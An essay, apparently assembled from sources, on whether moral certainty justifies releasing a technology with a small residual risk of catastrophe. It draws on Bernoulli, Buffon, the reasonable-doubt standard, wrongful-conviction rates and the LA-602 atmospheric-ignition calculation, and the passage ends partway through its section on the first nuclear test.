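# Deploying a technology when a small risk of catastrophe remains: is moral certainty enough?

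## What moral certainty means

Moral certainty is confidence high enough to act on, even though the judgment could still be false. The term began in late medieval theology, and philosophers, mathematicians and lawyers later adopted it for decisions that cannot wait for proof. It differs from absolute certainty, which leaves no possibility of error and which people rarely claim outside mathematical proofs.

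People rely on the weaker kind of certainty in nearly everything they do. This usually causes no trouble, because mistakes are noticed and corrected. But suppose a review board is deciding whether to release a new technical system. The members have read the test results, questioned the engineers and looked for ways the system might do enormous harm. They are sure it is safe but cannot prove it, and if they are wrong, no one will be able to undo the damage. May they approve the release?

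Whether moral certainty is enough depends partly on what the term means, and the people who developed the idea did not all mean the same thing by it.

### From the confessional to a fraction

Hubert (2023), in *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality*, credits the concept to Jean Gerson (1363–1429), a theologian in Paris. Gerson was responding to the problem of devout Christians who were afraid to take communion because they could not be certain that they had confessed properly, an anxiety called "scruples". He replied that communion required only moral certainty. Someone who had examined his conscience, had followed his own judgment and the good advice of others, and did not find himself guilty of mortal sin could take communion. If he still had slight doubts, he should act against them.

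But a doubt counted as slight only if the favourable judgment still seemed by far the more certain. If both sides looked equally probable, the person had to stop and find more grounds for a judgment by thinking, asking others or praying. Gerson set no numerical threshold. The communicant earned his clear conscience largely through the care he had taken.

René Descartes took the term from moral theology and applied it to claims about the world. In his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) he defined moral certainty as certainty "sufficient to regulate our behavior", the kind we have about things we never normally doubt although they could, strictly speaking, be false. People who have never been to Rome, for example, are morally certain that it exists. Similarly, a reader who finds a key that turns a coded message into sensible text can be morally certain of its meaning, although the writer might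 have used a different key and meant something else. Descartes contrasted this with a stronger certainty, in which we believe it wholly impossible that things are otherwise. He called it metaphysical certainty in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) and absolute certainty in the *Principles*. He held that in practical life one must often follow the most probable opinion and then treat it as settled, but in the search for truth he proposed to reject anything he could doubt at all.

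The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli (1654–1705) turned the idea into arithmetic. Bernoulli, in *The Art of Conjecturing*, which appeared in 1713 after his death, wrote complete certainty as 1 and probability as a fraction of it. A thing is morally certain, on his definition, if its probability "comes so close to complete certainty that the difference cannot be perceived". He gave 999/1000 as an example, in which case anything with a probability of 1/1000 is morally impossible. He did not insist on that fraction. He wanted the magistrates to fix one, perhaps 99/100 or perhaps 999/1000, so that a judge would have a constant reference point and could not favour one side. (Courts in the English-speaking world did later adopt moral certainty, without the number, and it merged into the standard of reasonable doubt.)

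In the foreword to his translation of Bernoulli's *On the Law of Large Numbers* (2005), Oscar Sheynin finds the proposal much less reasonable than the view of Christiaan Huygens, who left the required degree of certainty in civil life to common sense. Still, Bernoulli had a point about favouritism. A judge who sets a new threshold for each case can choose one that the party he prefers will meet, and so can a review board whose members want the product released.

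### Buffon's man of fifty-six

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon (1707–1788), thought he could find the threshold for moral certainty by looking at how people live. He set out his reasoning in a work published in 1777 (English version in Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca 2010, *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*). He argued that nothing affects people more than the fear of death, so a chance of death that a sensible person ignores can serve as a measure for all other fears, and for hopes too. A healthy man of 56, with mature reason and plenty of experience, does not fear dying within the next 24 hours, yet the mortality tables gave odds of only 10,189 to 1 that a man of that age would live out the day. If he is right to disregard that chance of the worst thing that can happen to him, he should disregard any equal or smaller chance of anything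 else. Buffon rounded the figure to 10,000, so he counted a probability below 1/10,000 as zero and considered something morally certain if the odds in its favour were better than 10,000 to 1.

In 1762 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, Jacob's nephew, wrote to Buffon that the tables include sick people, who do fear death. He argued that the chance of death a healthy man ignores must therefore be smaller than the table's figure, and suggested 1/100,000. Buffon conceded that a healthy man's chance of dying might be a little below 1/10,000, but doubted that it was as low as 1/100,000. He said that his main conclusions would hold either way.

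The choice of a day matters at least as much. On Buffon's own odds, the same man's chance of dying is about 1 in 1,500 within the week and about 1 in 28 within the year, which is high enough to justify making a will. If Buffon had asked about the next hour, the chance would have been about 1 in 245,000. He partly recognized that small chances add up. To dissuade a man from buying a daily ticket in a lottery with one prize and ten thousand blanks, he proposed an even bet that the man would die before winning. That bet makes sense only if the daily chances of dying and of winning are both above zero.

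People may ignore a small risk of death without being right to ignore it. Gibbon (1796), in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, agreed with Buffon that people ignore such a risk, but denied that this had anything to do with wisdom: "our courage is the effect of thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He imagined a public lottery held to choose someone for immediate death. A man who knew that his name was on one of ten thousand tickets would face almost exactly the odds Buffon described, but would probably be afraid.

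Others who tried to put a number on moral certainty reached different answers. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet calculated how sure a just society should be that it is not convicting an innocent person. His answer, as Daston (2007) recounts in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, was 144,767/144,768, which allows about one fourteenth of the error that Buffon allowed. *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, an English handbook, discusses Buffon and Condorcet briefly and dismisses the fraction as obviously arbitrary. It recommends at most that each man work out, as a private yardstick, what risk "his own temperament enables him to disregard".

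Buffon insisted that he was measuring the reasons for fear and hope, not the feelings themselves. But the mortality tables supplied only the figure of 10,189 to 1. He inferred from the man's calm that such odds amount to nothing, so his argument still depends on temperament. This may not matter much in a person's own affairs, where the handbook's advice seems sensible, but temperament is a poor basis for a review board's decisions. A bold chairman and a timid one would approve different systems on the same evidence, and neither boldness nor timidity gives a chairman any authority over the people who would bear the harm.

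### Probability, peace of mind and permission

The phrase "moral certainty" conflates a high probability that a judgment is true, a person's settled belief that it is true, and permission to act on it. Any one of these can be present without the others.

Gerson's anxious penitents may well have had excellent grounds for thinking that they had confessed properly, yet they remained anxious, like people who know the accident statistics and still dread flying. People can also feel hopeful or calm without good grounds. Buffon's lottery player is full of hope at odds of ten thousand to one against him, and if Gibbon was right, the man of 56 is calm because he has not thought about his risk of dying. A board can become calm without good grounds too, after a long meeting of people who agree with one another.

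Permission to act depends on more than a high probability or a feeling of certainty, and above all on what else one could do. One of Bernoulli's rules for conduct was to hold off in doubtful matters until one has learned more, and to take the safer course if there is no time to wait. In his example, a person who can escape a burning house only by jumping should jump from a lower storey rather than the roof, although neither jump is safe. That person is permitted to jump despite a real chance of injury and, presumably, while terrified. A hunter who is 999/1000 sure that the shape in the bushes is a deer may feel quite settled, but he is not permitted to fire if he could wait ten seconds and see it clearly.

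Bernoulli allowed people to treat the morally certain as absolutely certain on grounds of "necessity and use", because they can rarely get anything better and have to act anyway. A review board can usually wait, so if it goes ahead, it has to explain why the harm of delay outweighs whatever it might learn by waiting. A good outcome doesn't settle whether the board was entitled to go ahead. Bernoulli remarked that a man who sets out to throw three sixes at the first attempt acts foolishly even if he succeeds.

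Gerson and Descartes also differ on what moral certainty justifies. Hubert reads Gerson as holding that an act done with moral certainty is morally justified, so the person has no reason to reproach himself. Descartes seems to claim only that the person had good reason for the opinion he acted on. A board could therefore meet Descartes's standard, because its members believed what the evidence supported, and still have done wrong by running the risk at all.

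### What the fraction leaves out

A probability of error, however small, does not include how bad the error would be. The usual way to bring that in is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose that a new dam will save 10 lives by preventing floods, provided that it holds. If it bursts, 50,000 people will drown. The engineers have strengthened everything they know how to strengthen, and they still put the chance of a burst at 1 in 10,000. The probability of harm that remains after all the analysis and all the safeguards is the residual risk. Counted in lives, the expected value of building is

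0.9999 × 10 − 0.0001 × 50,000 ≈ 10 − 5 = 5.

On this reckoning the dam is worth building. If the residual risk were 1 in 1,000, which is "morally impossible" in Bernoulli's example, the sum would come to about −40. It would also come to about −40 if the risk stayed at 1 in 10,000 and the valley held 500,000 people. So a board that applied Buffon's fraction would treat the small valley and the large one alike, while expected value recommends the dam in only one of them. (Whether expected value is the right guide when probabilities are tiny is itself in dispute.)

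An irreversible catastrophe also differs in kind from other losses, because it is a very large harm that nobody can undo and that leaves no later chance to correct the mistake. When a dam bursts and drowns people, their deaths are permanent, but engineers elsewhere can study the wreck and build better dams. If a technology destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

Buffon considered the risk of ruin in gambling. In his example, two men who each have 100,000 pounds bet half of it on a fair throw. The expected monetary gain is zero, but Buffon thought the bet was bad for both men, because the winner gains a third of his final fortune while the loser loses half of his original one. If they bet everything, one man doubles his wealth and the other is left with nothing, a loss Buffon called infinitely greater than any gain. He also held that when a man risks a considerable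 part of the income he needs to live as he always has, no hope of gain, however great, can offset the risk.

Buffon's claim that no gain can make up for ruin is hard to reconcile with his rule that chances below 1/10,000 count as zero. The claim suggests that even a very small chance of ruin is too much, while the rule ignores that chance if it is small enough. Taken literally, the rule applies even to ruin, since he derived it from the chance of death, which is already the loss of everything for the man who dies. But a review board would want an argument for ignoring a small chance of ruin, and Buffon offers only the observation that men of 56 do not worry about their chance of dying.

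### When nobody knows the odds

In the dam example, someone supplied the figure of 1 in 10,000, but Bernoulli knew that such figures can be hard to obtain. Anyone can work out the chances for a die, because it has six faces and its maker has taken care that they come up equally easily. But he asked who could count the diseases that may attack a human body, or say how much more easily plague kills than dropsy.

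Bernoulli proposed estimating probabilities by observing and counting. Suppose an urn holds 3,000 white tokens and 2,000 black ones, and someone who does not know this repeatedly draws a token, notes its colour and puts it back. Bernoulli proved that after 25,550 draws, the observed share of white is more than 1,000 times as likely to lie between 29/50 and 31/50 as outside those limits. Making it 10,000 times as likely takes another 5,708 draws, as does each further tenfold increase. One can thus calculate in advance how many draws moral certainty about a frequency requires, provided that the contents of the urn stay the same.

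Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who corresponded with Bernoulli about the work, doubted that observations could ever give moral certainty. His letters include an objection that Bernoulli set out to answer, that new diseases keep arising. Bernoulli replied that people must then make new observations. That is a good reply for diseases with thousands of patients, but it helps little with a technology that no one has yet released, because there are no earlier releases to count. If the feared outcome is the end of humanity, people can never observe how often it happens.

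Buffon offered a quicker route to moral certainty. If an effect has occurred fourteen times in a row and its unknown cause must be constant, he put the odds that it will occur again at 16,384 to 1, which exceeds his own standard for moral certainty. He reached this figure by doubling the odds with each repetition. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from complete ignorance of how often the effect occurs, gives odds of only 15 to 1 after the same fourteen repetitions. The answers differ by a factor of more than a thousand because the two men made different assumptions about the unknown cause. In such cases there is no agreed probability, so a board member who announces a risk of "one in ten thousand" may be reporting mostly an assumption. A board that has inquired carefully and taken advice might still have moral certainty in Gerson's sense, yet be unable to say whether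 it has moral certainty in Buffon's.

### A risk for oneself and a risk for everyone

Buffon considered an objection that bears directly on the review board. An honest man who is keeping a large sum of money for a friend makes a written note of it the day he receives it, in case he dies, so he does not treat his chance of sudden death as zero. Buffon answered that people often do more for others than for themselves, and that the man writes the note out of honesty and for the owner's peace of mind, not out of fear. This answer may defend his claim about fear, but in giving it Buffon also concedes that a decent person guards someone else's money against a chance he would ignore for himself.

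When a board approves a dangerous technology, most of the people who would bear the harm have neither agreed to the risk nor had a chance to refuse it. Bernoulli warned against treating the more probable of two things as absolutely certain, or forcing it on others. It also matters whether people face a risk separately or together. If eight billion people each run a separate 1 in 10,000 risk of death, about 800,000 will die and the rest will survive. If there is instead a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single accident kills all eight billion, each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same, but the accident would leave no survivors. Buffon based his figure of 1 in 10,000 on a man's risk of dying on a given day, which the man doesn't think about when he gets up in the morning. That risk is his own, and he could not avoid it by staying in bed. It is unclear whether the same figure,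 or any figure found that way, can justify a risk that a few people choose to impose on everyone.

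## The criminal verdict: acting irreversibly on less than certainty

A jury that convicts someone of a capital crime also harms that person without their consent. The criminal verdict is arguably the oldest institution that lets people act irreversibly on moral certainty, and lawyers have argued for centuries about how sure a jury must be. Carey, in *Moral Certainty*, quotes a commentator who in 1677 defined the term as certainty that "may warrant the judge to proceed to the sentence of death".

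### How moral certainty became reasonable doubt

Medieval courts often left guilt to God by putting the accused through an ordeal, until the Church outlawed the practice in 1215. On the European continent, judges could then impose death only on "full proof", which meant two reliable witnesses or a confession. The courts also allowed torture to obtain confessions, which weakened the protection this rule gave the innocent. In England, jurors came to weigh the testimony for themselves. According to Shapiro, in *The Problem of Certainty and the Changing Status of Probable Proofs*, judges told them to look for moral certainty or a "satisfied conscience", a phrase from the same tradition of advice to troubled Christians as Gerson's.

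Shapiro finds the first recorded use of "beyond reasonable doubt" in the Boston Massacre trials of 1770, held after British soldiers fired into a crowd, though nothing suggests that anyone there thought the phrase was new. By 1783, as Newman (2019) notes in *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously*, a London judge was telling jurors that the defendant was entitled to an acquittal if any reasonable doubt remained. The legal historian James Whitman argued in *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2008) that the formula originally served to reassure jurors who feared for their souls if they condemned an innocent person. If he is right, it began as permission for conscientious people to act, much like Gerson's moral certainty, and only later came to protect the accused.

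The best-known definition of reasonable doubt comes from a murder trial in 1850. John Webster, who taught chemistry at Harvard, was accused of killing George Parkman, a Boston doctor to whom he owed money. Searchers had found human remains at the medical college where Webster worked, but no one could establish for certain that they were Parkman's. According to PBS, the standard until then had been proof "to an absolute certainty" that the dead body was the victim's. Lemuel Shaw, chief justice of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, told the jury in *Commonwealth v. Webster* that proof beyond reasonable doubt was enough. He said a reasonable doubt remains if jurors cannot say that they feel "an abiding conviction, to a moral certainty, of the truth of the charge". A merely possible doubt does not count, he explained, because everything in human affairs is open to some possible or imaginary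 doubt.

Shaw did not require absolute certainty because a law that did "would exclude circumstantial evidence altogether", allowing a careful murderer to escape conviction. But he told jurors that circumstantial evidence had to exclude every other hypothesis to a moral certainty, and that a single established fact inconsistent with guilt would defeat the charge, however plausible the rest looked. The defence claimed, for instance, that people had seen Parkman elsewhere after his supposed death. If true, this would have defeated the charge regardless of the other evidence. The jury convicted Webster. Before the state hanged him, he admitted the killing but denied having planned it.

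Many American courts copied Shaw's wording, but by the 1990s lawyers were asking whether jurors still understood it. Clarence Victor in Nebraska and Alfred Sandoval in California, both sentenced to death, argued that instructions containing the phrase "moral certainty" had let their juries convict on too little proof. Justice O'Connor (1994) wrote the US Supreme Court's opinion in both cases, *Victor v. Nebraska*. She accepted that a modern juror might take moral certainty to mean a probability lower than the Constitution requires. She also saw force in the argument that a juror could be morally certain without adequate proof, since one dictionary defined "moral" in this sense as "Based on strong likelihood or firm conviction, rather than on the actual evidence". These two worries concern the first section's distinction between a high probability and a settled mind.

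The Court upheld both convictions anyway, because the rest of the instructions had told the jurors to reach an abiding conviction based on the evidence. But O'Connor added that "we do not condone the use of the phrase". Four years earlier, in *Cage v. Louisiana*, the Court had struck down an instruction that combined moral certainty with the idea that only a "grave" or "substantial" doubt should lead to acquittal.

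In *Commonwealth vs. Gerald Russell* (2015), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court kept the phrase "moral certainty" but required trial courts to define it as "the highest degree of certainty possible in matters relating to human affairs", and to tell jurors that only what they had heard at the trial could justify it. The judges thought that Shaw's solemn language reminded jurors of the moral consequence of judging another person, and that plainer wording would lose this. They may be right about jurors, but a review board that borrowed the solemn language would still need to know how much evidence is enough.

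### A threshold from the costs of error

One way to answer is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in 1968. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant is guilty, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. If the jury convicts, the expected cost is the probability that he is innocent, 1 − *p*, multiplied by the cost of wrongly convicting. If it acquits, the expected cost is *p* multiplied by the cost of wrongly acquitting. Convicting is therefore the better choice when

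*p* × (cost of wrongly acquitting) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of wrongly convicting),

which rearranges to

*p* > 1 / (1 + cost of wrongly acquitting / cost of wrongly convicting).

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". This implies that a wrongful conviction is at least ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the threshold for conviction should be at least 1/(1 + 1/10) = 10/11, or about 91%. Benjamin Franklin put the number of guilty people at a hundred, which raises the minimum to 100/101, or about 99%.

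The same formula holds for any other action, with "wrongly acting" in place of "wrongly convicting" and "wrongly not acting" in place of "wrongly acquitting". In the earlier example of the dam, wrongly building would lead to 50,000 deaths and wrongly not building would lead to 10. The board should build only if the probability that the dam will hold exceeds 50,000/50,010, so the chance of a burst must be below about 1 in 5,000. This is the break-even probability, the probability of harm at which acting and not acting have equal expected value. With 500,000 people in the valley, it falls to about 1 in 50,000.

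This improves on Buffon's man of 56, because the threshold now depends on what is at stake. It also makes the older fractions easier to judge, because each implies a ratio of harms that people can debate. Bernoulli's 999/1000 is right if wrongly acting is 999 times as bad as wrongly holding back, and Condorcet's fraction is right if convicting an innocent person is 144,767 times as bad as freeing a guilty one. People will often disagree about such ratios, and a board that favours a release can still get the threshold it wants by exaggerating the harm of delay.

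Courts do not use the formula. They apply the same standard to theft and to murder, although a wrongful conviction for murder harms the defendant far more. They also refuse to say what probability of guilt is enough to convict, and Shaw told the Webster jury that even a strong probability "arising from the doctrine of chances" was not sufficient. A 1979 example from the law professor Charles Nesson suggests why. Twenty-five prisoners are in a yard. One of them hides in a shed while the other 24 kill a guard, and a distant witness cannot tell them apart. For any prisoner picked at random, the probability of guilt is 96%, which is above 10/11 (about 91%). Yet most people would refuse to convict him on that evidence, since it would be just as strong against the innocent man.

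A high probability may not be enough without evidence about the particular case. If 24 of a company's last 25 products proved harmless, that is some reason for optimism about the next one, but a board would still want someone to examine it.

### How often sure juries are wrong

A threshold of certainty is useful only if people can tell whether they have reached it. Jurors who think they are 99% sure may be right far less than 99% of the time, and a trial gives them no way to check. Some eminent judges have been confident that mistakes are rare. Learned Hand wrote in 1923 that the "ghost of the innocent man convicted" was "an unreal dream", and Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027% in 2006.

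Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, call Scalia's figure silly. It divides the known exonerations, nearly all for murder or rape, by all felony convictions, including those for car theft and tax evasion. It also counts every undiscovered mistake as a correct verdict. To get a better estimate, Gross and colleagues studied death sentences, because people search hard for errors in those cases. Death sentences make up less than a tenth of 1% of American prison sentences but accounted for about 12% of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012.

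Between 1973 and 2004, American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death. Of these, 117, or 1.6%, were exonerated through proceedings that began before the end of 2004. This share underestimates the error rate for at least two reasons. First, exoneration took ten years on average, and many of the prisoners had been sentenced only recently. Second, 36% had left death row for an ordinary prison sentence, after which lawyers and courts mostly stopped looking for mistakes and the prisoners' rate of exoneration fell to about one eighth of its earlier level.

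The researchers handled this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial before it ends. A patient who drops out after three years still provides three years of information. Likewise, each prisoner counted only for the time he remained under threat of execution. Gross and colleagues used the rate of exoneration over time among those still under threat to calculate that at least 4.1%, or about one in 24, would eventually be exonerated if everyone stayed under threat indefinitely.

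Exoneration is a legal decision, so a few of the 117 may have been guilty, but some innocent prisoners will never be able to prove their innocence. Gross and colleagues judged that the second problem was larger and called their estimate conservative. The Nation's *Most of the Innocent People Sentenced to Death Have Not Been Exonerated* reports that they also concluded it was "all but certain" that several of the people executed since 1973 were innocent.

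Almost all of these defendants had faced a jury that declared itself convinced of their guilt beyond reasonable doubt. These juries were probably surer than most, since surveys cited in National Geographic's *How Many People Are Wrongly Convicted* (2014) indicate that jurors with lingering doubts about guilt tend to choose life imprisonment over death. An error rate of 4.1% is compatible with Blackstone's ten to one, but it is 41 times the limit in Bernoulli's example of moral certainty and 410 times Buffon's limit.

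Unanimous juries still made these errors, partly because all the jurors had relied on the same evidence. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocence and the Death Penalty*, official misconduct appears in 70.5% of death-row exonerations and perjury or false accusation in 65%. If a witness lies convincingly, all twelve jurors are likely to believe him. Similarly, when the members of a review board all read the same flawed test report, their unanimity adds little assurance.

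### Whether scientists should accept or only report

A jury has to reach a verdict, and the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists also have to make decisions, because they accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, he argued, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. This depends on how serious a mistake would be, so scientists cannot leave the consequences of error to others. Rudner's example was a drug with a toxic ingredient. Before accepting that the amount is not lethal, we should demand much stronger evidence than we would for the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

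Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, weighed by how serious the error would be. Rudner also mentioned the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He wondered how high a probability its scientists had required for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would spread, why they had chosen that value, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

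Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should not accept hypotheses but report how probable they are. Whoever has to act can then weigh those probabilities together with the consequences. He pointed out that the same hypothesis may matter to many decisions. Suppose a laboratory is testing whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs more assurance than a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey, so no single standard for accepting the hypothesis can suit both. If the laboratory reports a probability of 99%, each can decide separately.

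This resembles a courtroom, where an expert witness testifies about the evidence and the jury decides whether to convict. Dividing the work this way also prevents a board's scientific advisers from hiding their own attitude to risk behind the word "safe".

Rudner had already argued that to say the probability is 99% is to accept a hypothesis, namely that the evidence supports that figure. Jeffrey could answer that a person can have a degree of confidence without accepting a statement about it, just as a person can be cold without accepting a claim about their temperature. That seems right about private confidence. But a scientist who publishes a figure must at some point stop checking the calculation, and how long she should keep checking depends partly on what people will do with the result.

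The philosopher Heather Douglas gave a stronger answer in 2000 by looking at the choices scientists make before they calculate any probability. Pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, disagreed about which showed cancer. Classifying the doubtful slides as malignant tends to overstate the danger and classifying them as benign tends to understate it, so the final probability depends on these choices. In principle the pathologists could report a probability for each slide, but someone would still have to decide which tissue features to record and which samples to discard as spoiled.

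Jeffrey's advice is incomplete but still worth following. Advisers should give a board probabilities and reasons, along with the doubtful choices behind them, and leave the verdict to the people responsible for it. But the board should not assume that the probabilities are free of judgments about which mistakes matter.

### Can high stakes take away knowledge?

Rudner's argument concerns when to accept a claim. Some philosophers have gone further and argued that the stakes affect whether a person knows it, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defended this view in 2002 with an example. A traveller in Boston asks a stranger whether the train to Providence stops at the small stations along the way, and he says yes, because the ticket office told him so. If she is on holiday and hardly cares, it seems natural to say that she now knows that it does. But if her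 career depends on getting to Foxboro, one of those stations, as soon as possible, it seems that she should check further and does not yet know, even though she has the same evidence.

The argument in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* (2009) combines two assumptions. People can know things without being absolutely certain of them, and someone who knows a thing is entitled to act on it. Suppose a traveler knows that a train stops at Foxboro. If the stakes rise until the small chance of error makes it unreasonable to board without checking, she is no longer entitled to act on that claim, so she no longer knows it, although her evidence hasn't changed.

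Opponents usually reject the second assumption and hold that the stakes change what one should do without changing what one knows. In a case that Jessica Brown described in 2008, a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning consults the notes again before removing a kidney. A student asks whether the surgeon doesn't already know which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she knows, but she should check because removing the wrong one would be terrible. The nurse's reply makes sense, which is a difficulty for Fantl and McGrath. Their view also implies that the traveller could come to know where the train stops by cancelling her appointment.

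The view that knowledge does not depend on the stakes seems simpler, because it lets people with the same evidence agree about what they know even if they have different things to lose. But both sides would tell the traveller and the surgeon to check. Both would also object to a board that reasons, "We know the system is safe, so we may release it." Fantl and McGrath would say that the board might not know this when a mistake would be catastrophic. Brown could grant that the board knows and still deny that it may go ahead.

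### Where a verdict differs from a release

The law's willingness to act on moral certainty gives only limited support to releasing a dangerous technology, partly because the harm of a wrongful conviction falls on the defendant and the people close to him. If 4.1% of the 7,482 death sentences were mistaken, about 300 people were wrongly sentenced to death over 32 years. That is terrible, but the rest of society survived and was able to debate these mistakes and change its courts.

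In a capital case, people can also correct a wrong verdict until the execution. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that fewer than one in five people sent to death row has been executed, and the Death Penalty Information Center counts 203 exonerations since 1973, after an average of 13 years under a death sentence. This protection is far from complete. Appeals generally concern procedural errors, as *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* explains, and rarely exonerate anyone. The Supreme Court held in *Herrera v. Collins* (1993) that new evidence of innocence does not by itself entitle a prisoner to federal relief. In 2024 Missouri executed Marcellus Williams although the local prosecutor had asked a court to set his conviction aside. Still, years usually pass between a death sentence and an execution, whereas a technology could cause harm soon after release, or in a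 way that nobody can halt once it has begun.

Finally, criminal courts decide thousands of cases, so researchers can study their errors and courts can try to reduce them. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* draws on a national registry in which 2,456 American exonerations, nearly 65% of the total, involved perjury or false accusation. Police and prosecutors can use such findings to decide which kinds of testimony to examine more carefully. But discovering these errors takes time. Gross and colleagues could estimate the rate of false convictions only because many people sentenced to death were still alive years later and their lawyers were still looking for evidence.

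## The first nuclear test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had no earlier nuclear explosions to study, and some of them briefly feared that the first one would kill everyone. In 1942, when about eight of them were working together in Berkeley, California, Edward Teller asked what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb exploded in it.

The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Light nuclei can also release energy by fusing, and air consists mostly of nitrogen, whose nuclei are fairly light. They normally repel each other because they all carry positive charge, but in extremely hot air they might collide fast enough to fuse. Teller's worry was that the bomb would supply the heat. If fusion then released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the neighbouring air would heat up too, its nitrogen would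 fuse, and the reaction would spread around the world. (People often describe this as setting the air on fire, but ordinary burning is a chemical reaction that releases millions of times less energy per atom.)

### Energy gained and energy lost

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller argued against this fear in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos laboratory report usually known as LA-602. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

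The energy gained each second, per nitrogen nucleus, is

½ × *n* × *σ* × *v* × *Q*.

Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, *v* is the speed at which they approach each other, and *Q* is the energy one fusion releases. The cross section, *σ*, is the effective target area one nucleus presents to another. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

The air loses energy through its electrons, which at this temperature have broken free of their atoms and take energy from the fast nuclei. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off radiation called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating anything nearby.

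Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse, which gave a cross section of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). They assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, although some of the possible reactions release less. They also assumed that all of this energy stayed where it was released and went first to the nuclei, where it would do the most to keep the reaction going.

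Even so, the losses were always larger. The three authors called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It is in the thousands at lower temperatures but shrinks as the air gets hotter, falling to about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. They described this as the only disquieting feature of their results and wanted better measurements of the cross section. Since the gain is proportional to the cross section, a true value above 3.2 barns would have made the gains exceed the losses at that temperature. Later measurements suggest that the cross section never exceeds 1 barn, in which case the safety factor never falls below about 3.2.

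To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume of air. The helium nuclei produced by fusion travel about 57 metres before they give up their energy, so a smaller hot region would lose too much of that energy. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would require the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all of the energy went into the air. The paper estimates that at most 1% would, which raises the requirement to 150,000 tonnes. The bomb in the first test contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

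They also checked a reaction that turns two nitrogen nuclei into carbon and oxygen. These heavier products stop within about 7 metres, so the bomb would need to heat only about one five-hundredth as much air. But the reaction releases less energy, so the safety factor is larger.

Hydrogen bombs worried them more, because less of the energy from such a bomb escapes as radiation. They reasoned that light leaving a very large hot region would collide with electrons and carry off still more energy. This process, called Compton scattering, would remove more energy than bremsstrahlung at some temperatures.

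### What a bounding argument proves

LA-602 is a bounding argument, which means it makes the most dangerous assumption at each uncertain step and shows that the harm still does not follow. This method is powerful when nobody knows the odds. Bernoulli needed thousands of draws from his urn to become morally certain of a frequency, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed only an upper limit on how likely nitrogen nuclei are to fuse.

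When every assumption errs towards danger, a safety factor of 1.6 may be more reassuring than a factor of 10 based on best guesses, though an engineer who got 1.6 from her best guesses would be right to worry. Neither figure is a probability, and turning 1.6 into a chance of catastrophe would require further assumptions about how wrong the bounds could be.

A bounding argument covers only the dangers its authors thought of, as these three knew. They showed that a simple wave of fusion spreading through the air would die out, but conceded that "some other less simple mode of burning" remained a distant possibility. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through its shock and radioactivity. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but thought further work highly desirable because the argument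 was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

Their summary on the first page is bolder. It begins by claiming only that no chain reaction in air is "likely", but ends by claiming that Compton scattering "will make a chain reaction in air impossible". Both statements can be true if "impossible" means impossible according to the physics in the calculation, since the doubts at the end of the paper concern whether that physics is complete. Still, a general who read only the summary might have believed he had absolute certainty, when the paper as a whole claimed something closer to moral certainty. The official history of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, said that "science and common sense" had established the impossibility, though it also allowed that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the earth remained.

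Physicists have since confirmed the conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated what it would take to start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the sea. They found that the air could not sustain one at all. The oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they hold, and a 20-million-megaton bomb to start the reaction, about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

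### What the physicists knew before the test

The first test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. LA-602 is dated August 1946, thirteen months later, although some retellings place it before the test. So it cannot show by itself how strong the argument was at the time of the decision to go ahead.

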